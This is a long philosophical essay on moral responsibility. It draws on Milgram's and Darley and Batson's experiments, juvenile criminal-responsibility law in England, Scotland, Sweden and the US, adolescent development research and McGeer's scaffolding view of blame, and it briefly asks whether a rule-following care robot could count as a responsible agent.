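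If orderlies on a medicine round can report a skipped check without fear, the home may discover that the wristband scanner is too slow for anyone to finish the round on time. But the Toyota story does not show how much dropping blame helped by itself, because the company also began to look for deeper causes and to treat its workers with respect. A manager could do both and still blame an orderly who skipped the check out of laziness.

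Gogoshin recommends controlling AI systems before they are deployed. The people with a legitimate stake in a system should know how it works, how often and how badly it fails, and whose interests it serves, and should consent to its use. For the care robot, these people would include the residents. Those who consent would share responsibility for the decision to use a system, and would be readier to treat its errors as something to fix. This proposal develops the 2021 paper's demand for social consensus about which jobs robots should do, but it shifts responsibility from the robot to the people who deploy it.

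Gogoshin's 2025 dissertation, *From Moral Influence to Moral Autonomy*, redefines responsible agency as susceptibility to praise and blame, which allows people to comply with social demands and makes it appropriate to hold them to account when they don't. This susceptibility falls short of moral autonomy, which Gogoshin regards as the true benchmark of moral agency. A person can respond readily to blame, apologising and changing course, without ever attending to the reasons the blame was fitting. Doing right can even mean defying other people's disapproval. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Dane Leigh Gogoshin* page lists a February 2026 *Aeon* essay on how some people manage this, "Going Against the Moral Grain".

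The new definition deals with the habitual wrongdoer, who is responsible if he is susceptible to sanctions. A swindler who behaves impeccably when he is afraid of being caught plainly meets this condition, however long his record. So does Marek, if a word from the manager would get him to check wristbands again. The definition also removes an ambiguity in the 2021 paper, which described responsible agency sometimes as sensitivity to praise and blame and sometimes as the capacity to conform. In humans the two go together, because we learn to conform by being sensitive to other people's approval. Gogoshin noticed at the time that machines can comply without these sensitivities, while humans need them at least until they can respond to moral reasons directly.

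Whether the robot still qualifies depends on how it came to keep the rules. A robot that learns from disapproval might count as susceptible, much as it would have for Schlick. This is uncertain, though, because the dissertation's phrase is "social-prudential sensitivities", and a machine that adjusts its settings when people complain may not care what they think of it. The answer is clearer for a robot whose designers got everything right from the start. It would check wristbands more reliably than Marek, but it would not be a responsible agent, because praise and blame would make no difference to it.

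## Ordinary adults under pressure: whether full members meet the ideal

Gogoshin warned that stricter requirements for responsibility would exclude many people who now belong to the moral community. That warning is partly a claim about psychology, and there is evidence that bears on it. Since the 1960s, psychologists have put healthy adults in situations with an obvious moral reason to do something and fairly mild pressure not to, and large numbers have given in.

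### The hurried seminarians

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, reported an experiment with 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on the jobs that suit seminary graduates, and then walked to the next building to record it. An assistant told some students that they were already late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. The experimenters had placed a man on the route, slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned as each student passed.

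Five of the eight students with time to spare offered some help (63 per cent), as did ten of the twenty-two who had to go straight over (45 per cent) and one of the ten who were late (10 per cent). Several students stepped over the man on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference, but 53 per cent of the students who had just read the parable helped, against 29 per cent of the others, so a larger study might have found an effect.

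Afterwards almost all of them said that, on reflection, he might have needed help. Some had not thought so as they passed, but others apparently had, and they arrived anxious. Darley and Batson point out that these students were hurrying because somebody was waiting for them, so they were torn between that person and the man they passed.

The torn students had no obvious gap in their agency. They saw a reason to stop and a reason to go on, and acted on the second. We may think they chose badly, but people who choose badly are the ones we usually blame.

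The students who did not take in the scene are more like people who forget things. The philosophers Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas imagine Randy, who promises to buy bourbon on his way to work, starts thinking about a paper he is writing and goes past the shop. He never decides to break his promise, yet he seems to owe an apology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, a leading model of attention holds that the mind scores what a person could attend to by how much it matters to his aims, and he attends to whatever scores highest. Murray and Vargas think that mechanisms like this respond to reasons, which would give Randy the control that responsibility requires. If so, a student whose mind was on his appointment may be responsible for failing to notice a groaning man. He would have a better excuse if only something as loud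 as a scream could have caught his attention.

### Milgram's volunteers

For the best-known experiment, reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what he said was a study of memory, and paid them $4.50 each for turning up. A rigged draw made every volunteer the "teacher" and Milgram's accomplice the "learner". The experimenter, a stern man in a grey coat, strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. He then pressed the teacher to give the learner an electric shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch every time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The shocks were fake, apart from a 45-volt sample that each teacher felt for himself.

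The learner did not protest until the 300-volt shock, when he pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. If the teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter gave up to four replies in a fixed order, from "Please continue" to telling him that he had no other choice and must go on. If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended and he kept the money he had been paid.

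Yale psychology students who read a description of the procedure predicted, on average, that about 1 person in 100 would continue to the end, at 450 volts. Of the 40 men, 26 did. The other 14 stopped between 300 and 375 volts. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered, and one businessman muttered "Oh God, let's stop it" but continued to the end.

In a 2009 study, Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's procedure, using a version in which the learner first calls out in distress at 150 volts. He ended every session there because, as The Psychologist reports, 79 per cent of Milgram's participants who went past that point had continued to the maximum. In Burger's study 70 per cent were willing to go on, against 82.5 per cent in Milgram's, even though Burger had told his participants more than once that they could leave and keep their payment. So this kind of obedience did not disappear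 after the 1960s. But Burger screened out people the experience might upset, and he could only infer how many would have continued to the maximum.

### What the participants thought they were doing

In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram attributed his results to what he called the agentic state, in which a person under authority stops seeing himself as the author of his acts and sees himself as the instrument of someone else's wishes. If this were literally true, the obedient participants would have lost their agency for an hour, and Strawson might have classed them with people who were not themselves at the time.

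The theory that obedient participants saw themselves as mere instruments does not fit what happened in the laboratory. Participants trembled, which people who saw themselves that way would have little reason to do. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, an open textbook, many participants tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answers as they read out the options. The Psychologist describes how Matthew Hollander transcribed recordings of 117 participants and studied how they resisted, whether or not they went to the end. In Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, McCauley objects that the theory cannot explain the people who refused, since they were in the same situation.

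Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, think that participants in Milgram's experiments continued because they believed in what they were doing. The experimenter and the learner made rival moral claims on them, and those who identified with the scientific project sided with the experimenter. Participants tended to go along when he said that the experiment required it, but typically refused when he said that they had no choice, which is hard to explain if they were blindly following orders. They add that Milgram ran about 30 variants, in which the share of people who reached 450 volts ranged from none to nearly all, and that most participants overall stopped before that point.

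Tests of this idea have had mixed results. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, gave people an online analogue of Milgram's task. In two studies, those who thought they were advancing neuroscience went further than those who thought they were advancing social science, but a third study did not replicate this. Le and Caspar (2026), in *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*, had participants give a victim real, mildly painful shocks. Those who identified more with the experimenter were no more likely to obey.

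David Kaposi and David Sumeghy doubt that the participants were serving science. They studied 136 recorded sessions from versions in which the learner protests aloud. Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* that no fully obedient participant kept to the memory-test procedure throughout. These participants broke it in 48.4 per cent of the shock sequences, most often by reading out questions while the learner was screaming. People who later quit broke it in 30.6 per cent of theirs. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that the experimenter, by letting the procedure break down without comment, was coercing people who no longer knew what rules applied. The two rates are not quite comparable, because violations became more common as the voltage rose and the people who quit left before the highest voltages. A participant who forgets to announce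 the voltage may also be panicking, which does not show that he has stopped caring about the science.

Other participants may not have believed in the shocks. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. They report that in 18 of 23 variants, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who had doubts. Milgram thought that nearly everyone in his 1963 study believed. When he asked the men how painful the last shocks had been, their average answer was 13.42 out of 14. Participants' later reports may be unreliable, since a man who has apparently tortured a stranger would like to think that he saw through the trick. But a participant who honestly thought the learner was safe has an excuse, and if the believers held back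 more, they were responding to the learner's pain.

### Not knowing one's own reasons

People explain their behaviour badly in calmer settings too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 passers-by in a shop to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the causes of their behaviour and offer plausible guesses instead.

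Ben Newell and David Shanks reassessed this work in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014) and were not convinced. Shoppers tended to look at the stockings from left to right. If a shopper prefers each new pair as long as it is no worse than the one before, she will choose the rightmost pair without caring about position, and she is telling the truth when she says that position was not her reason. That seems a fair criticism of the stockings experiment, but it is harder to apply to another finding that Nisbett and Wilson cite. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when there are other witnesses, and insist that the other witnesses made no difference to them.

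The philosopher John Doris builds a general argument on findings like these in *Talking to Our Selves* (2015). Many theories hold that people exercise agency when they reflect accurately on what they are doing and why, and act accordingly. Doris calls a cause of someone's behaviour a "defeater" if, on learning of it, she would not accept it as a reason for what she did. Psychologists keep finding defeaters in unexpected places, so we can rarely rule them out. Doris concludes that we are rarely entitled to say that someone is exercising agency in this reflective sense.

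This test divides the hurried seminarians in the same way as before. A student who walked on because someone was waiting for him can accept that as his reason, but one who was too rushed to notice the man would be unlikely to say that being late was a good reason for not noticing.

Doris drops the requirement of accurate reflection rather than conclude that hardly anyone is responsible. On his view, people exercise agency when their behaviour expresses their values, and they discover and shape those values largely by explaining themselves to one another, even when the explanations are partly wrong. The seminarian who tells a friend "I'm not the sort of person who walks past" may be mistaken about past behaviour and still be more likely to stop next time. Doris and Gogoshin agree that philosophers have asked too much of ordinary people, but Doris still requires an agent to have values, and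 the care robot may not have any.

### Capacities that come and go

In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Vargas thinks that the capacity to respond to moral reasons is a collection of abilities to notice moral considerations and act on them, not a single capacity that a person simply has or lacks. These abilities work better in some circumstances than in others, and to be responsible for an act, a person must have them in the circumstances in which he acts. Roughly, he must be such that he would notice and act on the relevant considerations in a suitable proportion of similar situations. Vargas sets that proportion by asking which standard would best help people become more sensitive to moral considerations over time.

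On this view, a seminarian with ten minutes to spare may be fully capable of responding to a man in a doorway, but may be less capable when running late. Some older evidence suggests that individuals do vary like this. Darley and Batson mention a 1928 study by Hartshorne and May, which found that someone who was honest in one situation was not particularly likely to be honest in the next.

It is hard to say which situations count as similar. If we describe the situation in enough detail, including the student's mood and what he was thinking about, he would walk past every time, and every failure counts as an incapacity. If we describe it as "meeting someone who may need help", nearly everyone has the capacity and the experiments make no difference. Vargas needs a description in between, and his forward-looking standard gives some guidance. Excusing everyone who walks past because they are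 late for an appointment would do little good, since people who expect blame for walking past may learn to notice those who need help.

### Could the obedient participants have stopped?

Defenders of demanding conditions can reply that people can have a capacity and fail to use it, as a pianist who hits a wrong note can still play. But if that reply covered every failure, nothing could show that someone was incapable. Defenders therefore need to say what would show that the 26 men who went to 450 volts in Milgram's experiment could have stopped.

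The 14 men who stopped had heard some or all of the same four replies, and all of them stopped within six switches of the first pounding on the wall. Some got up from the chair, and one said, "I'm sorry I can't do that to a man." Their refusals show that the situation did not make stopping impossible for people in general. They do not show that any particular obedient man could have stopped, because he may have lacked the others' ability to do so. The same limit applies to the one late seminarian in ten who helped. Perhaps every late student had a one-in-ten chance of stopping, or perhaps one in ten would always have stopped and the rest never would. An experiment that tests each person once cannot distinguish these possibilities, which have very different implications for what the students who did not help were capable of.

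Milgram's other variants provide better evidence. According to Scientific American, when the teacher sat in the same room as the learner, the share who went to the end fell from 65 to 40 per cent. Unless the volunteers for that version were unusually kind, some of the men who obeyed from behind a wall would have stopped without it. The reason to stop, the other man's suffering, was the same in both versions, so at least some of the obedient men could act on that reason when they could see it. This supports Vargas, because it suggests that the ability depends on circumstances, and it counts against anyone who says these men lacked it.

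Hanna Pickard argues that the desires of people with addictions are not literally irresistible, since many will turn down a drug for a modest reward or when a police officer is standing beside them. An obedient participant would likewise almost certainly have stopped for fifty dollars, or if a policeman had walked in. But he might still have been unable to stop for the learner's sake, just as Mele's agoraphobic man would leave his house in a fire but not for his daughter's wedding. The same-room version is a better test because it makes the moral reason clearer to the participant without adding a reason of another kind.

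Many of the obedient men questioned the experimenter, protested or asked to stop, then pressed the next switch when he said "Please continue". Writing for The Open University, Kaposi says that participants quit as soon as they thought the experimenter was rude. But he thinks "Please continue" was not really polite, because it brushed their worries aside, and that participants were astonishingly vulnerable to the violence hidden in such small remarks. Even so, the men who protested and carried on had asked permission to stop without trying to leave, so their protests do not show that they were unable to leave.

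Most of these men are responsible by Fischer and Ravizza's test. Their distress is good evidence that they recognised a moral reason to stop, and the test requires only one possible situation in which they would have acted on a sufficient reason. Wallace's condition is harder to apply, because he asks whether people could govern themselves by moral reasons, and some of the men plainly found that very difficult. But difficulty alone does not excuse much. We still expect people to get up early for work when they find it hard. The obedient participants seem to deserve less blame than someone who would have given the same shocks without pressure, but they still seem responsible.

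### Real agents as defective copies

Elijah Millgram would object to the way this debate starts. In *Bounded Agency* (2019), he complains that philosophers describe an ideal agent, who perhaps always knows what she is doing and is fully committed to it, and then treat real people as defective versions of her. He proposes to study real agency in its own terms, following research on bounded rationality, which studies the rules of thumb people use because they have limited time and information. A rule of thumb that works well in one environment works badly in another, and he thinks the same is true of ways of being an agent. Someone who lives by making plans does well in an orderly society and badly in a failed state. An ideal agent would have to change her whole way of deciding whenever her surroundings changed, and he doubts that we can make sense of what would keep her committed to the same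 project.

This is helpful up to a point when applied to the experiments. Keeping appointments and trusting scientists at respectable universities are good habits in most settings. These habits failed the seminarians and volunteers who relied on them, but relying on them was not a malfunction.

However, we cannot use Millgram's own account of agency to determine who is responsible. He thinks the central feature of an agent is determination, the ability to stay on course despite distractions and reasons to turn aside. By that standard, the student who stepped over the man in the doorway and the teacher who pressed on to 450 volts both did rather well, but moral agency sometimes requires people to abandon what they are doing. Millgram's argument against an ideal that works in every environment also does not apply to the more modest ideal of stopping to help someone because he needs it. Sixteen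 of the seminarians offered help, and some of them presumably did so for that reason.

Gogoshin's warning therefore applies to some requirements but not others. If responsibility required people to respond to moral reasons every time, or to know accurately why they act, a great many adults would not be responsible for at least some of what they do. Few philosophers who defend demanding conditions want that. They require capacities, and the evidence suggests that nearly all these adults had the capacities but used them unevenly. The obedient men were conscious, formed intentions and felt for the learner, and many could have acted on that feeling if the experiment had been set up slightly differently.

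The experiments raise at least as serious a problem for Gogoshin's own standard. Milgram notes that his participants had learned from childhood not to hurt people against their will, and 26 of 40 broke that norm within an hour because a stranger told them to go on. Gogoshin could say that they were conforming to another norm, that of doing what you have agreed to do. But to decide which norm they should have followed, they had to weigh one against the other, and an agent needs more than reliable conformity to do that. A care robot that pressed the switches to the end would have followed its instructions, but the businessman who muttered to himself and carried on knew there was a reason to stop, which is why it makes sense to blame him.

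## Children and adolescents: responsibility acquired by degrees

The seminarians and Milgram's volunteers had moral capacities but used them unevenly. Children are still acquiring theirs, and no specific age marks the point at which they have enough. Strawson thought that parents handle this by treating a small child partly as someone to train and partly, but increasingly, as someone who can wrong them. "Rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances," he wrote. Lawmakers cannot be so gradual, because a court has to know whether it may try a particular child.

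### Where lawmakers draw the line

Most countries set a minimum age of criminal responsibility, below which courts cannot convict or punish a child. Under the old English common law, that age was seven. Courts presumed that a child from seven until fourteen was *doli incapax*, incapable of crime, but the prosecution could overturn the presumption by proving that this particular child knew he was doing wrong.

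In his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1769), William Blackstone described two boys, aged nine and ten, whom courts had sentenced to death for killing their companions. One had hidden himself and the other had hidden his victim's body, and the courts took this to show that they could tell good from evil. The ten-year-old was hanged. But hiding a body shows only that a child expects to get into trouble. Later judges treated running away as weak evidence, since a child who has merely been naughty may run away too.

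By the twentieth century the prosecution had to prove that the child knew the act was seriously wrong. It was never quite clear what sort of wrong this meant. *Responsibility and the Young Person* (1998) cites a 1984 case in which Lord Justice Goff refused to accept that the test was one of morality. Parliament raised the minimum age of criminal responsibility to eight in 1933 and to ten in 1963. So when two ten-year-old boys killed the toddler James Bulger in 1993, a court could try them, but the prosecution had to prove that they knew the act was seriously wrong. They could not have been prosecuted in Canada, where the minimum age was twelve.

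The legal scholar Glanville Williams complained in 1954 that the presumption protected the wrong children. The more warped a child's moral standards were, the safer he was from the courts, even though by then they were more likely to send him to a probation officer or a foster home than to prison. Such a child resembles JoJo, but Williams thought he was the one who most needed the law's attention. Parliament abolished the presumption in 1998, and in 2009 the House of Lords held in *R v JTB* that this had also abolished the underlying defence. The defendant, who was twelve at the time of his offences, therefore could not rely on his claim that he had not thought he was doing anything wrong.

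| Jurisdiction | Minimum age | Rule for younger children | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 10 | Courts must presume that they cannot be guilty | End of *doli incapax* for ages 10 to 13 in 1998 |
| Scotland | 12 | They cannot commit an offence | Rise from 8 in 2021 |
| Sweden | 15, but 14 for the gravest crimes | Courts may not sentence them | Cut from 15 in September 2026, due to lapse in September 2031 |

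The minimum age of criminal responsibility is a poor guide to how many children end up in court. Hall (2026), in *Testing the Scope of the Act*, explains that Scotland has a separate system of children's hearings, designed to keep children out of the criminal courts, although the chief prosecutor can still prosecute anyone aged 12 or over. In England and Wales there is pressure to raise the minimum age, including a call from the Bar Council, which represents barristers, to make it 14 (Family Law, *Bar Council calls for minimum age of criminal responsibility to rise to 14*).

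Sweden, by contrast, has voted to lower its age limit for some serious crimes. The limit had stood at 15 since 1864 (Vallentin, *Historisk ændring*, 2026). The government first proposed 13 for crimes with a minimum sentence of four years, arguing that serious crime was reaching ever younger children (Regeringen, *Sänkt straffbarhetsålder för allvarliga brott*). A government-appointed commissioner had recommended 14, and most of the 126 bodies consulted, including the police and the prison service, opposed 13 (CTV News, *Swedish parliament cuts age of criminal responsibility to 14*). The government dropped its plan in June 2026 (Reuters, *Sweden drops plan to lower age of criminal responsibility to 13*, 2026). In August parliament voted 281 to 66 for 14. The crimes covered include murder, aggravated rape and gross weapons offences (NRK, *SVT*, 2026).

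Parliament made the change temporary. Under Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i brottsbalken* (2026), the limit returns to 15 for all crimes on 10 September 2031, but the lower limit still applies to crimes committed before then. A fourteen-year-old could therefore go to prison for a murder committed on 9 September 2031 but not for one committed the next day, even though fourteen-year-olds will be no less mature.

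The two sides in Sweden mostly addressed different questions. As Vallentin reports, the justice minister argued that the existing system failed to protect the public, give victims redress or break the destructive patterns around these children. Critics doubted that fourteen-year-olds can understand the consequences of what they do, and the children's charity Erikshjälpen made a similar point about maturity in *14-year-olds can now be sentenced to prison in Sweden* (2026). Even if the minister was right about protection, the critics could still be right about what fourteen-year-olds understand.

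The wording of the Swedish rule helps to explain this. It bars courts from sentencing anyone for an act committed before the age of 15, but it does not deny that the child committed a crime. Police may investigate such acts, and Riksdag's *Better opportunities to investigate offences committed by children under the age of 15* describes new powers, from July 2026, to search these children and collect their biometric data in more cases. The Swedish age limit therefore determines whom the state may punish, while the English and Scottish rules are at least phrased as claims about who can be guilty.

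The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child recommends a minimum age of 14, as Kron (2026), in *Sänkt straffbarhetsålder*, notes. In its General Comment No. 24 (2019), the Committee asked countries to set the age at 14 at least, and to take account of evidence that the capacity for abstract reasoning is still developing at 12 and 13. It also urged them never to lower an existing limit, and criticised exceptions for serious crimes, which it thought usually came from public pressure and not from an understanding of child development. Sweden's new age meets the recommended number and goes against both of these other pieces of advice. The objection to exceptions seems right if the age is meant to track capacity, since a child does not understand more because the crime is worse. (One could reply that it takes less understanding to see that murder is wrong than to see that fraud is.)

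### Responsible, but less to blame

Above the minimum age, youth can still limit punishment. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution forbids the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. Christopher Simmons was 17 when he and a younger friend broke into a woman's house in Missouri, tied her up and threw her from a bridge to drown. He had planned the murder and told his friends that they could get away with it because they were minors.

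Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, gave three reasons for thinking that adolescents are less culpable than adults. They are less mature, and so more often reckless. They are more vulnerable to pressure, especially from their peers, and less able to leave a bad environment. Their characters are also still forming, so even a terrible crime is weaker evidence of a settled bad character. The first two reasons concern how well adolescents can control what they do. The third concerns attributability, or how far the crime reflects what the person is like.

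The Court still regarded Simmons as responsible, and he went to prison for life without parole. It treated his youth as a mitigating factor, which reduces blame without removing it, rather than as an excuse or an exemption.

Kennedy admitted that some people under 18 are already more mature than some adults will ever be. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, thought juries should therefore consider each defendant's maturity. Kennedy replied that the brutality of a crime might make jurors forget the defendant's youth, and that even expert psychologists find it hard to tell passing immaturity from a character beyond repair. *Doli incapax* had relied on courts to judge each child's understanding, but the Court in *Roper* did not trust them to make a similar judgment when a life was at stake. The fallibility of juries is a good reason for a fixed age, but it leaves open how culpable any particular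 seventeen-year-old is.

Justice Antonin Scalia, also dissenting, accused the American Psychological Association of inconsistency. In an earlier abortion case, the association had told the Court that by 14 or 15 young people reason about moral dilemmas much as adults do, but in *Roper* it argued that 16- and 17-year-olds were too immature for the death penalty.

### Reasoning before restraint

In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested whether different abilities mature at different ages. They assessed 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries, including China, Colombia, Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. Cognitive capacity (the basic mental abilities that support logical thinking, such as working memory) reached adult levels at around 16. Psychosocial maturity (the ability to restrain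 oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations) did not do so until after 18. The researchers concluded that age limits could reasonably differ by legal purpose, and be higher where self-restraint matters more.

Suppose Amina is sixteen. On Tuesday a doctor explains the options for her injured knee. She asks sensible questions, takes a leaflet home and decides against an operation. On Saturday night she is on a footbridge with four friends who are dropping stones on to the road below. One of them hands her a stone, everyone is laughing, and she drops it. If the doctor had asked her on Tuesday whether dropping stones on to a road could kill someone, she would have said yes at once.

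Amina can be mature enough for one situation and not for another. She can be competent to decide about her knee, because that decision leaves time for the kind of thinking she already does well. On the bridge she understands the reason not to drop the stone, but she is worse than most adults at acting on it in that company. In an earlier experiment by Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg (2005), 306 people played a driving game either alone or with two friends of their own age present. Company made people take more risks, and the effect was stronger for adolescents than for adults. Vargas's claim that moral abilities vary with circumstances therefore seems to apply especially to Amina. It doesn't follow that she is blameless, any more than it did for Milgram's obedient men.

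Icenogle and colleagues compared people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people as they grew up. Their results are also averages, and some sixteen-year-olds have more self-control than some adults of thirty. The age of 16 also depends on which abilities researchers measure. Brenden Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2023) combined four datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35, with 23 measures of executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and control their thinking. Performance improved rapidly between 10 and 15 but did not settle at adult levels until 18 to 20. These results suggest that the calmer abilities may also mature later than 16, but they don't refute the idea of a gap, because the study did not test how adolescents behave when they are excited or among friends.

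The findings also fit Simmons's own case rather badly. He talked about the murder beforehand and had time to think, and in that sort of situation a seventeen-year-old should reason much as an adult does. Kennedy's point about unformed character still applies to Simmons, since a person can carefully plan to act on values that he will later be ashamed of.

### Blame that helps to create what it presupposes

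Parents start to blame their children before the children become responsive to moral reasons. A mother who asks her four-year-old "How could you do that to your sister?" speaks as if he already understood what he did and could have acted on that understanding. On many views of responsibility she is making a mistake, though perhaps a useful one. *Scaffolding Agency* (McGeer, 2018) makes this way of addressing people central to responsibility at every age.

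McGeer thinks that followers of Strawson have usually taken one of two unsatisfactory positions. Some hold that a responsible agent is whoever the accepted norms count as one. On that view, a whole community could not be wrong about who is responsible. Yet in the sixteenth century, a French court heard a criminal complaint against the rats of Autun for eating grain, and their able defence lawyer never argued that rats were the wrong sort of defendant. Others hold that blame is a response to a capacity the wrongdoer had when she acted, such as a capacity to respond to moral reasons. McGeer objects that if she had this capacity and it failed on one occasion, the failure looks like a glitch, and we would have more reason to console her than to condemn her.

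McGeer suggests that the capacity to respond to moral reasons is a skill. It comes in degrees, takes practice, and decays without feedback from other people. Blame is a large part of that feedback. McGeer calls it *proleptic*, a term she takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, because blame helps bring about the capacity it presupposes.

Suppose Ben, who is nine, reads his sister's diary aloud to his friends. She is furious, and her anger shows him that he ought to have cared about her privacy. She is also calling on him to explain himself or admit that he was wrong. If all goes well, he sees what he did, feels bad and apologises, and she forgives him. By forgiving him, she treats him as someone she can trust to do better, which makes him more confident that he can. Ben might instead protest that she read his messages last month. McGeer counts this as a success too, provided they go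 on to work out what they owe each other, because one or both will then have learned something about the reasons that applied.

McGeer argues that to be responsible, Ben needs only a susceptibility to this kind of influence, "experienced as a form of moral address". He need not have been able to resist the temptation when he opened the diary. When his sister tells him that he could have done otherwise, she is partly exhorting him, and her words are true because he has a skill he can develop. The commentary *Does Accountability Require Agency?* adds a reason to blame Ben rather than his well-behaved brother, even if Ben could not reasonably have been expected to avoid the harm. Something probably went wrong in Ben's agency, and blame can help him to put it right.

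### Sensitivity to reasons or to approval

Gogoshin (2023), in *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility*, asks whether being susceptible to blame leads people to do the right things for the wrong reasons. Ben may leave the diary alone next time because it is private, or because he hates it when his sister is angry with him. Gogoshin grants that McGeer's answer is sophisticated and takes account of how far people depend on one another for moral knowledge and how fragile moral motivation is. But Gogoshin thinks it fails because McGeer redefines sensitivity to moral reasons to fit our practices, and so overlooks the genuine kind. Gogoshin would rather accept that our practices produce responsible agents, only some of whom come to be moved by moral reasons themselves.

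In a 2021 paper on robots, Gogoshin writes that parents use rewards and sanctions to get children to comply long before the children can grasp why an act is wrong. Parents and teachers later add explanations, hoping the child will come to care about the reasons directly. But a habit formed by reward persists after the reward has stopped, so it may be impossible to tell which motive remains. Blame may even distract the child from the moral reason, since fear of embarrassment can easily crowd out concern for the person he has hurt.

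Gogoshin's argument is weaker for children than for adults, however. The man in the sports bar already knew that promises matter, but Gogoshin allows that for a developing agent, resentment may arrive with the moral reason. Ben may never have thought about privacy until he saw his sister's face. Her anger stings, but it also directs his attention to something he had overlooked, and it is hard to see how he could learn this without some response from her.

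Experiments suggest that children have both kinds of motive early on. Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2012) found that five-year-olds shared more and stole less when another child was watching, which is what Gogoshin would expect. But Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) found that 20-month-olds were willing to help an adult without any reward. Those who received a material reward for helping were less likely to help afterwards, whereas praise had no such effect. So approval does not seem to weaken a child's wish to help as material rewards can. Helping someone pick up a dropped object is very different from resisting temptation, though, so this is only modest support for McGeer. Holroyd, in *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility*, defends a version of McGeer's view on which we respond both to reasons and to what our audience expects of us.

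The two motives lead to different behavior when the audience approves of the wrong things. *Scaffolding Bad Moral Agents* (2025) discusses street gangs and online incel communities as environments that undermine moral agency. Swedish ministers defended their reform by pointing to gangs that recruit young people for serious crimes, according to Scottish Legal News' *Sweden to reduce minimum age of criminal responsibility to 13*. A fourteen-year-old who has learned only to seek approval will adapt to a gang as readily as he once adapted to his parents. If another boy hesitates when the gang tells him to hurt someone, even though nobody he cares about would blame him for doing it, that is better evidence that he has learned a moral reason. By Gogoshin's standard, the first boy may already be a responsible agent, because he is so open to praise and blame.

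### What training can and cannot show

The fact that holding a child responsible improves her does not show that she is responsible. Parents put two-year-olds on the bottom stair for biting, and it may work, but few people think that a two-year-old deserves blame. *Do Virtue Ethicists Parent Poorly?* (2024) argues more generally that the standard for evaluating conduct must be kept apart from the question of how to educate children successfully. Likewise, if scolding made Amina more defiant, that would be a reason to try something else, but it would not show that she had done nothing blameworthy on the bridge.

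Who may do the blaming also differs. *Relational Responsibility* points out that parents may discipline their own children, while other adults need to have been given that authority, as teachers are. Ben's sister has no authority to discipline him, but she can still resent what he did to her. If blaming a child were only a way of training him, her resentment would be out of place unless their parents had put her in charge.

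McGeer's condition is stricter than it first appears, because Ben has to experience the blame as moral address. A toddler who stops biting because his mother's voice frightens him does not meet it. One sign that a child meets it is that he can argue back. When Ben says that his sister did the same to him, he has understood the blame as a demand that must be fair to bind him. Children also learn to make excuses and apologize to end a scolding, so a single "sorry" proves little. But a child who can tell a fair complaint from an unfair one, and who objects when adults blame someone else unfairly, is doing more than avoiding trouble.

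Gogoshin's later definition, on which responsible agency is susceptibility to praise and blame, has more difficulty with children. A four-year-old who wants to please his mother is more susceptible than most people. Gogoshin could exclude him by also requiring reliable compliance, since four-year-olds are not very reliable, but then a well-behaved girl of eight would be as responsible as a well-behaved adult, which hardly anyone believes. She does not yet understand well enough why the rules matter, when they conflict and when to break them. By Wallace's standard she is responsible for some things, such as lying to a friend, but not yet for others.

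If Ben could not have resisted when he opened the diary, Wallace would say that it is unfair to blame him, however much he later gains from the blame. McGeer answers by changing what it means to deserve blame. She asks whether Ben deserves a response that exhorts him to do better, and she thinks that we fail to respect people if we withhold the feedback their moral capacities depend on. This is convincing when an angry sister gives Ben an unhappy afternoon. It is much less convincing for a prison sentence, and McGeer says that her view undermines the case for retributive punishment. The Swedish parliament voted on the same occasion to reduce the sentence discounts for young offenders, and CTV News reports that people under 18 can now go to prison for up to 18 years. A fourteen-year-old may be responsible enough to owe his victim's family an answer for what he did, but keeping him in prison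 until he is 32 is not justified by the fact that blame could help him become a better person.

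## Psychopathy and autism: whether responsibility needs empathy

Ben could learn from his sister's anger because he minded when he saw that he had hurt her. Some adults seem never to mind, and philosophers disagree about whether it is fair to blame them for what they do. The usual example is people with psychopathy, a set of personality traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Autism often comes up too, because psychologists have also described autistic people as lacking empathy.

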